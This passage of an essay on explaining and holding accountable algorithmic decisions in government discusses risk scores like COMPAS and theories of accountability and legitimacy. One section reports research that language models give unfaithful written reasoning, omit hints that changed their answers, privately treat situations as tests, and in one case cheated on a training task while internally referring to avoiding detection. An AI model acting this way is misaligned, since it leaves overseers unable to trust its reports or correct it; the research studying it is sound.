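After-the-fact explanations of how networks classify images are often poor as well. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that most affected a network's answer. Rudin shows two nearly identical maps for one photograph of a dog, the first explaining why it might be a Siberian husky and the second why it might be a transverse flute. Counterfactual explanations are no better, because a change too small to see can make a network give a completely different label.

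Rudin believes that designers can build some interpretability into image networks without losing accuracy. Her group has made a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of stored examples. A birdwatcher can see that it compared two beaks and disagree with the match. But the birdwatcher still cannot follow how the network measured the likeness, because a conventional deep network does that step.

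Nobody has a readable formula that plays Go as well as AlphaGo or writes a letter as well as a modern language model. For public bodies, this matters mainly in work that involves language. In March 2025, for example, the US State Department announced that it would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media posts for support of terrorist groups. A readable model might look for certain phrases, but it would confuse people who supported a group with people who condemned it or reported the news. For a task like this, an agency has to choose between an opaque program, human readers and no search.

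### When a language model gives its own reasons

Language models can answer "why?" in fluent English. Many also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. An official could attach this text to a decision, and it would read much like the reasons a careful colleague might give. But a model generates its reasons the same way it generates any other text, and nothing guarantees that they describe what led to the answer.

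In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of components estimated the approximate total while another computed that the last digit was 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and add the tens. This description justifies the answer, because the method proves that 95 is right, but it is false as a causal explanation.

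A second Anthropic experiment that year examined reasoning that a person might rely on. Yanda Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note claiming that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25% of these cases. In the rest, it argued for the answer without mentioning the hint that had changed it.

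Models have some ability to report on themselves. An October 2025 paper listed in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* gives evidence that they can sometimes detect their own internal states. Researchers added the pattern for a concept to a network's activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model identified the concept about 20% of the time, which is evidence of a real ability but one that an appeal court could hardly depend on.

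Newer models may put even less of their reasoning into words. Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. He added that OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

People also give reasons that did not lead to their decisions. Judges may decide on instinct and write the argument later, but appeal courts can still check whether the argument supports the result. An agency could treat a language model's reasons in the same way, as a proposed justification that an official must check against the file. This would catch bad arguments, but not a model that favoured applicants from certain addresses and wrote a good argument each time.

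An agency could check whether a model's decisions depend on address by running it on hundreds of files, changing only the address, and counting how often the decision changes. This is a counterfactual test of the whole system. Courts cannot run it on a judge, who would remember the first file. Wachter and her co-authors think large statistical studies uncover systematic bias better than explanations of single decisions do.

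### Looking inside the network

If a model's explanations of its own decisions are unreliable, researchers can try to read its internal activity. In the most ambitious version of this work, mechanistic interpretability, they try to identify a network's parts and show how they combine to produce its behaviour. A full account of this kind would be faithful by definition.

Researchers are far from being able to explain a machine's decisions. Lindsey says his team at Anthropic used to concentrate on fully understanding how networks work. The team now favours research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because Claude and other AI systems have misbehaved and somebody has to find out why. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues described it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a turn away from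 "ambitious reverse-engineering".

Even identifying which parts of a network matter is difficult. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and found two internal features, or patterns of activity, that both seemed to stand for green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature mattered when the question was about the numerical code that computers use for green. It would therefore have been wrong, though plausible, to explain the answer about grass by citing that feature.

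The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features and asked it to rank them by how likely they were to affect an answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing would average 0.5, it scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions. With information about what each feature connected to, its score improved to 0.355, which is still closer to guessing than to perfect.

Translating internal activity into ordinary language has gone better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to turn a list of internal numbers into a description, and another copy to turn the description back into numbers. The closer the second list is to the first, the more information the description must have carried. When they applied this to Claude Opus 4.6 before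 its release, some descriptions indicated that the model was treating a situation as a test, though it had not written this anywhere, and other methods confirmed the finding. Anthropic also reports that in one case Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task and the descriptions referred to avoiding detection.

These descriptions have the same weakness as other after-the-fact explanations. The training rewards text from which the second copy can recover the numbers, and does not directly reward true text. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, warns that descriptions can contain false claims. It also notes some better evidence. When researchers edited a description and fed the resulting numbers back into the model, its output changed accordingly. Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve and test tools that inspect a model's internal activity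 directly, because its written reasoning may reveal less.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata is more hopeful about understanding the networks themselves. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped establish the view that single neurons usually do several unrelated jobs, but he now thinks it was mostly mistaken. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a public language model, he estimates that about 90% of neuron responses have one main job and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons in an older model. He treats the 90% figure as a rough guide because it depends on what counts as a single job.

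In a forum reply in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the work but notes that outsiders cannot tell whether it applies to companies' private models. As with the probes of AlphaZero, knowing what each neuron responds to does not show which neurons changed a particular decision.

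## What democratic accountability requires

An explanation, even a faithful one, makes a decision-maker accountable only if they have to give it to someone who can act on it. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, such as an official or an agency, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office, can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

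All of these conditions have to hold. An agency that issues a press release about its new software explains its conduct, but no particular forum can question the agency. If it invites comments before buying the software, people can influence the decision, but the agency has not yet answered for anything. Bovens uses the word "consequences" because "sanctions" would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but can still be very effective at getting redress. A forum that blocks or changes a decision also imposes a consequence.

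Busuioc applies this scheme to AI in government, where a program usually advises an official instead of deciding alone. The forum then needs to know both how the program reached its output and what the official did with it.

### One sentence, step by step

In February 2013, someone fired a shotgun twice at a house in La Crosse, Wisconsin. Police caught Eric Loomis after a short car chase. He denied involvement in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a stolen vehicle. According to Chesterman, Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a "high risk to the community". Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment.

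In Bovens's terms, Horne was the actor and the appeal court was the forum. Horne gave an account, and the appeal court could check most of it. The file showed, for example, that Loomis was already on probation for dealing in prescription drugs. But because the software's workings were secret, Horne did not know how it had produced the scores and could not tell the appeal court. The secrecy also made his other reasons harder to assess. COMPAS's formulas count a person's criminal record and, for the violence score, whether he was on probation, so the scores may have repeated reasons that Horne had already given. Without the weights, the appeal court could not tell whether the scores added anything.

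If Northpointe had published the weights, the appeal judges would have had the information, but their lack of expertise would have limited the questions they could ask. A lawyer who cannot read the formula will not think to ask whether it counts the same fact twice, though a statistician might.

If the score had come from a large neural network, also published in full, an expert could have reproduced the score and said how often such scores are wrong, but could not have explained why Loomis got his. Intrinsic opacity prevents this explanation, which leaves the forum with less to judge. The appeal court could still have asked whether the network predicts well in general and whether Horne relied on it too heavily, but it could not have decided whether the score gave sensible weight to the facts about Loomis.

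An appeal court can order a new sentence, but Busuioc points out that someone has to diagnose a failure before it can be corrected. Defendants who cannot see how a score works cannot report its mistakes, so the agency that uses it does not learn about them.

A new sentence would also have corrected only the judge's part in the decision. Somebody else had completed the questionnaire, Northpointe's statisticians had chosen the weights, and officials had bought the software. Bovens calls this division of responsibility the problem of many hands. A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, make its head answer for everyone, or judge each person on their contribution. Bovens considers the last option the most morally adequate, but it requires the forum to find out who did what.

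Busuioc thinks managers should prefer interpretable models and have independent experts test the tools they buy. Officials who rely on a tool must know broadly how it works and where it may fail. That is a fair demand on managers, because they can refuse to buy a tool. It is harder on a judge who did not choose the tool and has never seen the formula, though the judge can still give the score less weight.

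People outside the courtroom make some of the most important choices about a risk score. Designers, for example, have to choose which of the fairness standards that divided ProPublica and Northpointe a score should meet. Busuioc calls this a political choice. One defendant's appeal is a poor place to settle it. With COMPAS, computer scientists argued about it after courts were already using the scores.

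It is also unclear to whom the company must answer. Deborah Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, objects that Bovens describes only settled practices, in which the actor and the forum agree that the actor owes an explanation. On Bovens's account, a president who denied owing one would not be accountable at all. The objection is weaker where a law imposes the duty, because the duty then holds whether or not the president accepts it. Johnson thinks people build accountability over time, partly by demanding explanations before anyone accepts the duty to give them. Everyone agrees that a judge owes reasons to an appeal court, but it is still unsettled whether a software company owes any to a defendant.

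### Transparency, responsibility, legitimacy and public acceptance

Accountability is different from transparency, though Johnson complains that people often equate them. A city that publishes its whole fraud-detection program is transparent, but it isn't accountable if nobody has the job of examining the program and no official has to answer questions about it. An agency can also be accountable while keeping its program secret from the public. For example, an audit office might examine the program in confidence and report to a minister who can cancel the contract.

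Responsibility concerns who caused something or had a duty to prevent it. Bovens notes that officials often leave before it becomes obvious that their rules do not work. A manager who bought a faulty program and then retired is still responsible for the purchase, though perhaps no forum can make her explain it. Conversely, a British minister may have to answer to parliament for a civil servant's mistake she knew nothing about.

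Legitimacy is the right to make a decision. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, ask why Magistrate Smith, and not Joe, may set someone's bail. Even if Joe decided fairly and answered for every decision to a panel of his neighbours, he would have no right to decide. A jury has that right, although it never has to explain its verdict. Stone and Mittelstadt think COMPAS raises the same question about Northpointe, which gained influence over pretrial detention that the state had held.

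Public acceptance is easier to measure than legitimacy, and people sometimes confuse the two. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that Volkswagen had a good reputation until its misconduct came out. Chesterman describes how the company wrote software that made its cars seem cleaner in regulators' emissions tests than they were on the road. The public accepted Volkswagen while it was deceiving the forum that was supposed to check it. Conversely, a judge who releases a hated defendant may be unpopular but is still accountable if the judge's reasons survive an appeal.

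Stone and Mittelstadt expect the public to be especially poor at judging automated systems, because people get used to systems they deal with every day, numbers look objective, and companies keep many details secret.

### Answering to a standard and answering to the people

In *Accountability* (2014), Jeremy Waldron distinguishes forensic accountability from agent accountability. In forensic accountability, a tribunal measures someone's conduct against an established norm. In agent accountability, an agent owes an account of the work to the person they act for, and that person decides how to assess it.

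Waldron gives the example of an estate agent. The agent's client can dismiss him because she dislikes the houses he finds, even if he has broken no rule. He cannot tell her to find out for herself what he has been doing. He owes her that information, in a form she can understand if that is humanly possible, even if she trusts him completely and has no thought of dismissing him.

Waldron considers agent accountability fundamental to democracy because officials do the people's business. Loomis's appeal was a matter of forensic accountability, since the appeal court had to decide whether Judge Horne had followed the law. But Wisconsin circuit judges, unlike federal judges, are elected, so Horne was also accountable to voters, who could remove him by whatever standard they liked.

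An audit mainly serves forensic accountability, because an auditor needs a standard to test against. She can check whether a risk score uses a forbidden input or makes more mistakes than a contract allows, but she can't settle which mistakes matter most or whether a county should score defendants at all. COMPAS might well have passed an audit that tested only whether equal scores meant equal risk, though voters might have cared more about the racial gap in error rates that ProPublica found.

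Audits can still help the people hold their agents to account, usually through intermediaries. Civil servants answer to ministers, ministers to parliament, and members of parliament to voters. Bovens notes that audit offices can expose waste but usually cannot enforce their recommendations, so they depend on parliament to put pressure on the minister. An audit report is useful only if somebody in that chain reads it and asks questions.

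Waldron's example of the estate agent also suggests how to answer an agency that calls its software too complicated to explain. If officials owe the public an intelligible account, they should not choose a tool that prevents them from giving one when a readable tool would be adequate. If no readable tool exists, the words "humanly possible" excuse them from explaining each calculation, but they would still have to explain why they chose the tool and what they did to check it.

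A recent case shows why people need both kinds of accountability. According to Pamuk, there were reports of 1,400 revoked visas in the first month and a half after the US State Department began its AI search of foreign students' posts. The government did not show the students the evidence against them or explain to the public how officials were using the tool. American voters could demand an account because the department acts on their behalf. The students cannot vote in the US, so they depend on courts to hold officials to the law.

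### Three harms of opacity

Chesterman argues that opacity can lead to inferior, impermissible or illegitimate decisions.

Decisions made without scrutiny may be worse, because scrutiny catches mistakes and discourages bad conduct. Uber, for example, designed a version of its app that identified users who seemed to work for regulators, so that regulators could gather less evidence. Opacity also does damage when no one acts in bad faith, since outsiders cannot see that a program relies on poor data. Busuioc describes how such an error can grow. If a program wrongly marks a neighbourhood as high in crime, the police send more officers there and make more arrests. The program then learns from those arrests, which seem to confirm its prediction.

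A decision is impermissible if the law or morality forbids it even when it is accurate. Chesterman says a judge may not give people of one race longer sentences, whatever the statistics show, and a program should not do so either. An opaque program can discriminate without people noticing. Amazon used ten years of data to train a program to screen job applications, and the program learned to mark women down. The company's programmers discovered this and shut the program down, but a woman who had received only a rejection would have had little chance of finding out.

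Chesterman's category of illegitimate decisions covers those in which the process matters as much as the answer. He would object to sentences based on a secret score even if the score never made a mistake about future crime and did not discriminate, because a court's authority depends partly on reasoning in public. Lazar's publicity requirement is similar but applies to public power in general.

The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. A confidential audit can reveal bad data and hidden discrimination, and so reduce the first two harms. But it cannot make the reasoning public, so it is much less useful to a court than to a tax office deciding which returns to inspect.

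### Do officials defer to the scores?

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's answer more than one's own judgment. Busuioc cites psychological research on it and gives the example of pilots who blindly follow a navigation system into error. She also cites Mary Cummings's suggestion that automated tools can be "moral buffers" that let people feel less responsible for a decision. Chesterman adds complacency, in which people stop paying attention. Google abandoned one self-driving feature after a test user napped behind the wheel. These findings and examples give reason to worry that judges may respond to automated tools in the same ways, but they don't show that judges do.

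In a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, laypeople judged defendants' risk with an algorithm's help. Busuioc reports that participants followed its advice selectively, raising their risk predictions for Black defendants and lowering them for white ones. They were also poor at judging how well the algorithm performed. But the participants had no legal training, and their predictions didn't affect anyone's liberty.

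Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan ran a controlled experiment in which 340 judges read about an invented case. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a relatively poor defendant and less likely to imprison a better-off one. Giving Compass presents this as evidence that risk assessments can widen disparities in sentencing. The evidence is stronger because the participants were judges, though they considered the case on paper, without lawyers, a victim or a crowded court calendar.

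Many court officials resist the scores. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, studied a tool for predicting reoffending that Pennsylvania introduced for sentencing. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the judges she interviewed ignored the tool's recommendations, most often because they found them unhelpful. But after years of public pressure, the state's sentencing commission had removed the scores themselves from what judges saw. Judges who ignored this weakened version might have paid more attention to a score from 1 to 10. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, observed pretrial officers and described their personal and professional reasons for overriding a tool's recommendations.

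### Scores as protection from blame

The Canadian survey mentioned earlier, in which lawyers and judges valued this protection, is weak evidence. Chesterman takes it from an article of about four pages by the criminologist Kelly Hannah-Moffat, published in the Federal Sentencing Reporter in 2015. He says "many" of those surveyed held this view, but does not say how many people took part or how the researchers chose them. The result also concerns what people said they liked about the tools, so it cannot show that anybody decided a case differently. Still, the worry about blame appears even in Canada, where judges do not face elections.

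For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024), a sociologist at Northwestern University, studied hearings at which judges decide whether to release people before trial. These hearings typically last about five minutes. Between July 2022 and July 2023 he interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled them in four large American courts. He also interviewed 46 pretrial officers, prosecutors and public defenders, and spent 50 hours observing one of the courts.

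The judges considered the scores but did not always follow them. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown, said he liked to find out what had produced a high score, but found the number most useful when he had no time to read the file. Judge Garcia dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score came from a long criminal record. Esthappan later watched her detain a man with a low score because he had carried a gun with an extra-large magazine.

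Judges also used the scores to defend their decisions in public. Judge Hall admitted that he sometimes cited a score "as a justification" for releasing a defendant whom a victim wanted locked up. Most of the hearings Esthappan observed began with the judge saying that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided the day's decisions. When a score didn't support their ruling, judges would say they were ruling "despite" it and briefly assess the case in moral terms.

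Judges can shift blame to the tool, which makes it harder for a forum to find out who decided what. Esthappan concludes that they can shift accountability to it, but accountability in Bovens's sense cannot pass to a score, because a score cannot answer questions or face consequences. Shifting blame can sometimes help defendants, as when Hall used the score to resist pressure for a harsher decision. The more lenient decision may have been what the law required.

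The study has limits. Esthappan chose the four courts partly for convenience, and court administrators helped him reach the judges. The judges who agreed to talk may differ from those who did not. Interviews show how judges describe their reasons, but people do not always know or admit why they made a decision. Interviews also cannot show how many defendants stayed in jail because of a score.

Other research that Esthappan cites fills some of these gaps. In a national survey by Matthew DeMichele and colleagues, 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial scores, and 79% said they always or often decided in line with them. If the same judges answered both questions, at least 16% regularly decided in line with the scores without regularly agreeing with them. Some may have deferred to the tool or protected themselves, though a judge can also reach the same result as the tool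 for different reasons.

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang reported in 2023 that judges became more likely to override the scores with harsher decisions after a shocking local event, such as the arrest of another released defendant for a violent crime. Defendants who came before them after the event were no more dangerous than earlier ones, so fear of blame is a plausible explanation.

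Elections can make this worse. In two of Esthappan's four counties, judges had to stand for re-election. Judges there and elsewhere feared news stories about people they had released, but he found no similar public process for people they had detained needlessly. Only mistaken releases are visible, because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if free. Agent accountability therefore pushes judges towards detention, and defendants need forensic review to contest their detention.

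That review depends on knowing how the score affected the decision, which even a published formula would not show. Courts could find out by having judges record a provisional decision before they see the score and a final one afterwards. Judges say they do not have time for this in a five-minute hearing, but even a few weeks of records would show how often the score changes a decision, and in which direction.

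## The argument that inscrutable decisions lack legitimacy

An official can answer every question about a decision and still have had no right to make it that way. Even if an appeal court could find out exactly how far a risk score had swayed a judge, people could still disagree about whether courts may use scores that nobody can explain. The best-known argument against using them comes from the philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). By "algocracy" he means a system of government in which computer programs collect and organise the information that officials use to make decisions, and thereby limit what people in the system can do. For example, a tax office would count if a program chose which returns its inspectors audit.

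Danaher worries that programs may produce decisions on grounds no human being can understand. People also worry, reasonably, about agencies that collect data on them without asking, and he thinks this concern about privacy has drawn attention away from the problem. An agency could get everyone's consent to use their data and still run a program whose decisions no one can understand.

### From opaque programs to illegitimate government

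The philosopher Bartek Chomanski (2022) sets out the argument in steps, which in slightly simpler words are these:

1. Government by algorithm relies on algorithms.
2. Algorithms are opaque.
3. Opacity prevents people from understanding decisions and taking an informed part in them.
4. Without understanding and informed participation, a government's decisions have no legitimacy.
5. Therefore opacity undermines legitimacy.
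6. Therefore government by algorithm undermines legitimacy.

The first premise is true by definition, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find fault with premise 2, 3 or 4.

Danaher himself concludes, more mildly, that growing reliance on such systems threatens legitimacy because it leaves people less scope to understand and take part in decisions. He also thinks legitimacy depends on both procedure and results. If only results mattered, a court could treat witnesses cruelly whenever that produced better evidence. But results must count for something, or a respectful process that clearly led to bad decisions would be beyond criticism. On this view, a government may sometimes have to trade public understanding for better outcomes.

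Danaher modelled the argument on David Estlund's case against epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. If laws are legitimate because they get things right, it seems to follow that the people who are better at getting things right should rule. Estlund replies that everyone subject to a procedure must be able to understand and accept the reasons for it. Rule by experts may fail this test, because experts may know more than they can put into words or explain to the public. Danaher thinks algorithms are even more likely to fail it.

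In some Amazon warehouses, Danaher explains, a program assigns each item to any shelf with room for it, so unrelated products sit side by side. The purpose is easy to understand, since the system wastes less and fills orders faster, but no worker could find anything without the program's directions. He fears that governments will gradually adopt programs in the same way, each for a good reason, until nobody can understand how public decisions are made.

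### Why citizens need to be able to tell

The argument depends most on premise 4, that legitimacy requires understanding. The strongest support for this premise is the publicity requirement that Seth Lazar defends in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*. In a democracy, people acquire the right to govern when the governed authorise them, and Lazar derives the requirement from this. He imagines a town that picks 100 litter constables by a secret computerised draw and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders a passer-by to pick up litter she did not drop. The town did appoint him, but he cannot prove it, and nobody in the street can distinguish him from a stranger giving orders. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him any authority.

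The example is convincing about who may decide but less helpful about how they should do so, because a constable with a badge might still choose whom to fine by a method nobody understands. Here Lazar relies on the idea that legitimate power has limits. Officials must apply known rules, treat like cases alike, and face removal if they do not. Citizens who cannot find out whether officials keep to these limits cannot enforce them, and are no longer the officials' equals. He adds that a community that acts on reasons it cannot understand governs itself less fully, as does a man who runs his life by horoscope, even if everything turns out well.

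Lazar requires only that a reasonably competent citizen be able to find out whether officials are using their power rightfully. He does not think anyone must explain every decision to everybody, or explain the inner calculations of a neural network. Citizens need to know which rules the system is supposed to apply, what data its makers used, whether it treats similar people similarly, whether a trivial change in the input would reverse the result, and who is responsible. An agency could find out and publish most of this even for a network as complex as AlphaGo's. It would struggle to provide evidence that the decisions rest on the right reasons, which Lazar also asks for. He therefore supports premise 4 only in a form that many opaque systems could largely satisfy.

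A stricter form of the argument holds that officials must connect a decision to the facts and the applicable rules in a way that the people affected can follow, or the decision fails a basic test of democratic legitimacy. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri's *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) attributes this view to Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari. Their argument starts from where courts and agencies get their authority. Voters elect a legislature, the legislature makes the law, and officials may coerce people only to carry it out. A person can check that officials are doing so only if they give her a reason that links the law to her own case. To fine a driver for speeding, for example, the police need a measurement of his speed. They cannot fine him for owning a sports car, even if sports car owners are more likely to speed.

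Risk scores look bad by this standard because they rest on what happened to other people with similar records, which would still be true if Northpointe published every weight. Part of the objection is therefore to statistics, whether or not the formula is readable. A judge also relies on other people's cases when she says that, in her experience, men like the defendant soon come back to court, so a strict ban on such reasoning would rule out much ordinary sentencing.

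*Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice* supports premise 4 in another way. Citizens must depend on the police and courts because the state claims a monopoly on force. To deserve their trust fully, an institution must be competent and structured to ensure that its staff do what people are counting on them to do, and citizens must have adequate reason to believe both. An opaque score can undermine that trust even if it is fair and more accurate than a judge. The paper accepts the odd consequence that a court might deserve trust and still lose legitimacy because people, for whatever reason, did not trust it. That comes close to confusing legitimacy with popularity.

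### Secret rules and simple ones

Some algorithms are not opaque, such as long division and the housing office's rule about unpaid rent and evictions. The argument depends only on the algorithms governments use being opaque, but many of those, most obviously COMPAS, are merely secret. If secrecy is the only obstacle, the argument supports an order to publish the formula, not a ban on using one.

Some harmful systems are simpler still. Lazar mentions Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used income averaging and sent thousands of people demands to repay welfare benefits. In an invented example, a casual worker earns 26,000 dollars in the first half of a year and nothing in the second half, when she claims benefits. Averaged over 26 fortnights, her income is 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so she appears to have earned that much while she was out of work and to owe money back. This calculation is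 easy to follow. The government had no lawful basis for it, and it harmed people because the rule was bad, not because it was inscrutable.

Danaher gives three reasons to expect opacity all the same. Companies and agencies protect their programs with secrecy laws, machine learning produces rules that no programmer chose, and new programs run on top of older ones written by other teams. The last point applies even to short formulas. A fraud rule might have only three inputs, one of them a credit score from a company that buys its data from several others, and perhaps nobody can follow the whole chain. So governments may well come to use more intrinsically opaque systems. But an agency can make premise 2 false for its own decisions if it can do its work with a readable model, as Rudin urges.

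### Contesting a decision without knowing the mechanism

Chomanski says that premise 3, that opacity prevents understanding and informed participation, seems true by definition. Opacity does prevent understanding, but people can take part in a dispute without knowing how a program works. The Australian worker needed only her payslips to show that the demand was wrong. ProPublica's reporters started a long public argument about whom COMPAS harms without ever seeing its full formula.

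This works best when people have their own evidence of the right answer. The worker knew what she had earned and had a payslip to show it. But a prisoner denied parole because a network predicts that he will reoffend has no such evidence, since the prediction is about something that has not happened. Like the woman whose welfare payments stopped, he can correct his file but cannot see how the network combined the facts in it. Opacity therefore damages participation most when a program makes predictions, as all risk-scoring programs do.

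A tax office might instead say only in general terms that its program looks for the people most likely to evade tax, without saying which factors lead to an audit. Danaher thinks this fails to respect citizens as moral equals, because they must be able to examine and criticise the factors, though not in very fine detail. The office could object that tax evaders would study the factors too. Lazar answers this sort of worry by saying that officials can explain the details to the public's representatives in private, as he thinks armed forces should when they use AI against an enemy.

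Publishing the details of a decision system does little for people who cannot use them. Chomanski imagines a town, Springfield, whose charter requires a public consultation before the council makes a binding decision. The council invites everybody but holds the meeting somewhere reachable only by helicopter. Similarly, anyone may learn to read code, but many people lack the time or money, and those assessed by welfare and criminal justice programs are often the least able to learn. He adds that counterfactual explanations do not remove the difficulty, because checking their accuracy also takes technical skill.

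But the townspeople could pool their money to send one delegate by helicopter. If the delegate asked their questions and reported back, they would have taken some part in the meeting. Lawyers, journalists and members of parliament often do this for other people. Danaher objects that citizens would then depend on experts, which replaces government by algorithm with epistocracy. He admits that citizens already depend on experts for many decisions, but doubts that this is worth preserving. The arrangement seems tolerable if the delegate works for the townspeople and they can replace him, and much less so if the council chooses him.

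Danaher also considers giving every citizen a personal AI assistant to interpret the government's programs. People would have to trust whoever built the assistant, and they might follow its advice without understanding the advice either. He cites the chess teams of the time, which paired a person with a computer. A top player could be a handicap to such a team because he second-guessed the computer too often.

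### Does legitimacy require understanding?

Read strictly, premise 4 would make most existing governments illegitimate, since few citizens understand how officials reach most decisions. Chomanski therefore proposes a weaker version, in which a lack of understanding and participation is a reason to think a decision less legitimate, but other reasons can outweigh it. Legitimacy then comes in degrees, and the conclusion is weaker too. A government that wants to rely on opaque algorithms has to justify doing so, but might succeed.

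Chomanski also argues that voters have little to lose. Learning about public policy takes effort and one vote almost never changes a result, so it is rational for most people not to bother. When some cities tried to involve residents in planning through mapping software, participation did not rise, probably for this reason. Voters who never expect to meet a child protection worker or a bail judge have even less incentive to study the programs these officials use. Since the public knows little about how decisions are made, with or without algorithms, he suggests judging the algorithms by whether they improve results.

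Being able to find out how a decision was made is valuable even if most people never try. Most people have never read a court judgment, but a judge who knows that a reporter or an opposing lawyer may read hers has a reason to be careful. Someone who has always ignored bail algorithms also has a reason to care about them once she is arrested. Her lawyer can then investigate a system that nobody has yet tried to understand, but he has much less to work with if nobody can understand it.

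Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity can make a government illegitimate, but only because it leads to breaches of the duties rulers owe the public and of the public's rights. If a minister hides her reasons for closing a hospital, for instance, the problem would be that she owed people those reasons. Algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to have such duties in the relevant sense, so Volkov concludes that standards of legitimacy designed for human rulers apply less strongly to them. He thinks opponents of rule by algorithm need new arguments, but he does not conclude that such rule is legitimate.

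That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to criticise a state with no human officials, because a program cannot owe anybody an explanation. But there are people behind every public system discussed so far. Judge Horne had a duty to give Loomis reasons whether or not he looked at a score. An official who cannot give the reasons he owes because of a tool he chose to use has breached that duty. Read this way, Volkov's account repairs Danaher's argument more than it refutes it, since it identifies whom to blame for the opacity and what they failed to do.

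### People as black boxes

Nobody can read a judge's brain either, and the reasons judges give may be a poor guide to how they decide. Chomanski cites a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konečni of bail hearings. The judges mentioned a complex set of factors, always including the defendant's ties to the community, but in practice they followed the prosecutor's recommendation. Later research elsewhere replicated the result. He also cites a study finding that juvenile court judges gave harsher sentences after the local football team unexpectedly lost.

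Findings like these support a complaint that Zerilli and co-authors made in 2019. According to the philosopher Amber Ross in *AI and the expert* (2022), they argue that many proposed regulations would hold AI to higher standards of transparency than people normally meet, and higher than necessary. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) answer that there may be a double standard, but it is appropriate.

The comparison between judges and algorithms changes when it includes the institutions around a judge. Lazar points out that people can learn which procedure a judge followed, what evidence she used, what rationale she gave and whether she treated like cases alike, without knowing her private motives. Ebbesen and Konečni discovered the mismatch in the bail hearings by comparing what judges said with what they did. Lazar accepts that officials who use algorithms could in principle answer the same questions,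 so the argument supports holding algorithms to the same standards as judges as much as it supports holding them to higher ones.

Stated reasons are useful even when they are not the real motives, because a lawyer can challenge them. If a judge says she is jailing a man because he has no ties to the town, his lawyer can call his mother and his employer to testify otherwise. Cross-examination similarly lets a lawyer test a witness who is simply sure of what he saw, by asking how far away he was standing and how dark it was. When the court has only a score, the lawyer has no stated reason to rebut. Juries are a harder case for this argument because they give the court no reasons. But jurors hear the evidence in open court, those who must agree on a verdict have to persuade one another, and the next defendant gets a different jury.

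The number of judges also matters. If 100 judges each hear 100 cases a year and one is irrationally hard on people from a certain housing estate, her bias affects at most 100 defendants a year, and comparison with the other judges' sentences may expose it. If all the courts follow one model with the same bias, it can affect any of the 10,000 cases, and there are no independent sentences to compare. Lazar makes the related point that Northpointe's chief executive could tell COMPAS's engineers to prefer one definition of fairness to another and so influence bail decisions in dozens of places. In the past, nobody could do that except through the proper legislative and judicial processes.

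This is a good reason to demand more of a model that many courts share than of a single judge. But it does not always favour judges, because those who grew up in the same society may share a prejudice that even a hundred of them will not cancel out. An agency, by contrast, can test one model on thousands of altered files and correct it everywhere at once. Danaher reports Tal Zarsky's argument that automation could protect minorities by limiting officials' discretion, but warns that programmers can build biases into a program too.

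Ross thinks opaque systems should be compared with experts rather than ordinary people. People rightly defer to doctors, engineers and weather forecasters without being able to follow their reasoning. In her view, people want transparency mainly as a sign that a process deserves trust, so an opaque system may be acceptable if other evidence shows that it does. A forecaster's predictions can be checked against the weather, and other forecasters can examine her reasoning. No one can examine an intrinsically opaque network's reasoning in this way, so the case for trusting it depends almost entirely on its record.

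### Good results as a substitute for reasons

Lazar considers an objection from medicine, for which he cites Alex John London's 2019 paper on black boxes in the field. Most patients would choose an effective medicine over one their doctor can explain, and regulators approve drugs that nobody fully understands. Lazar replies that medicine has three features that government often lacks: researchers can test a treatment in trials, patients in a good health system have reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing, whereas defendants and prosecutors usually do not.

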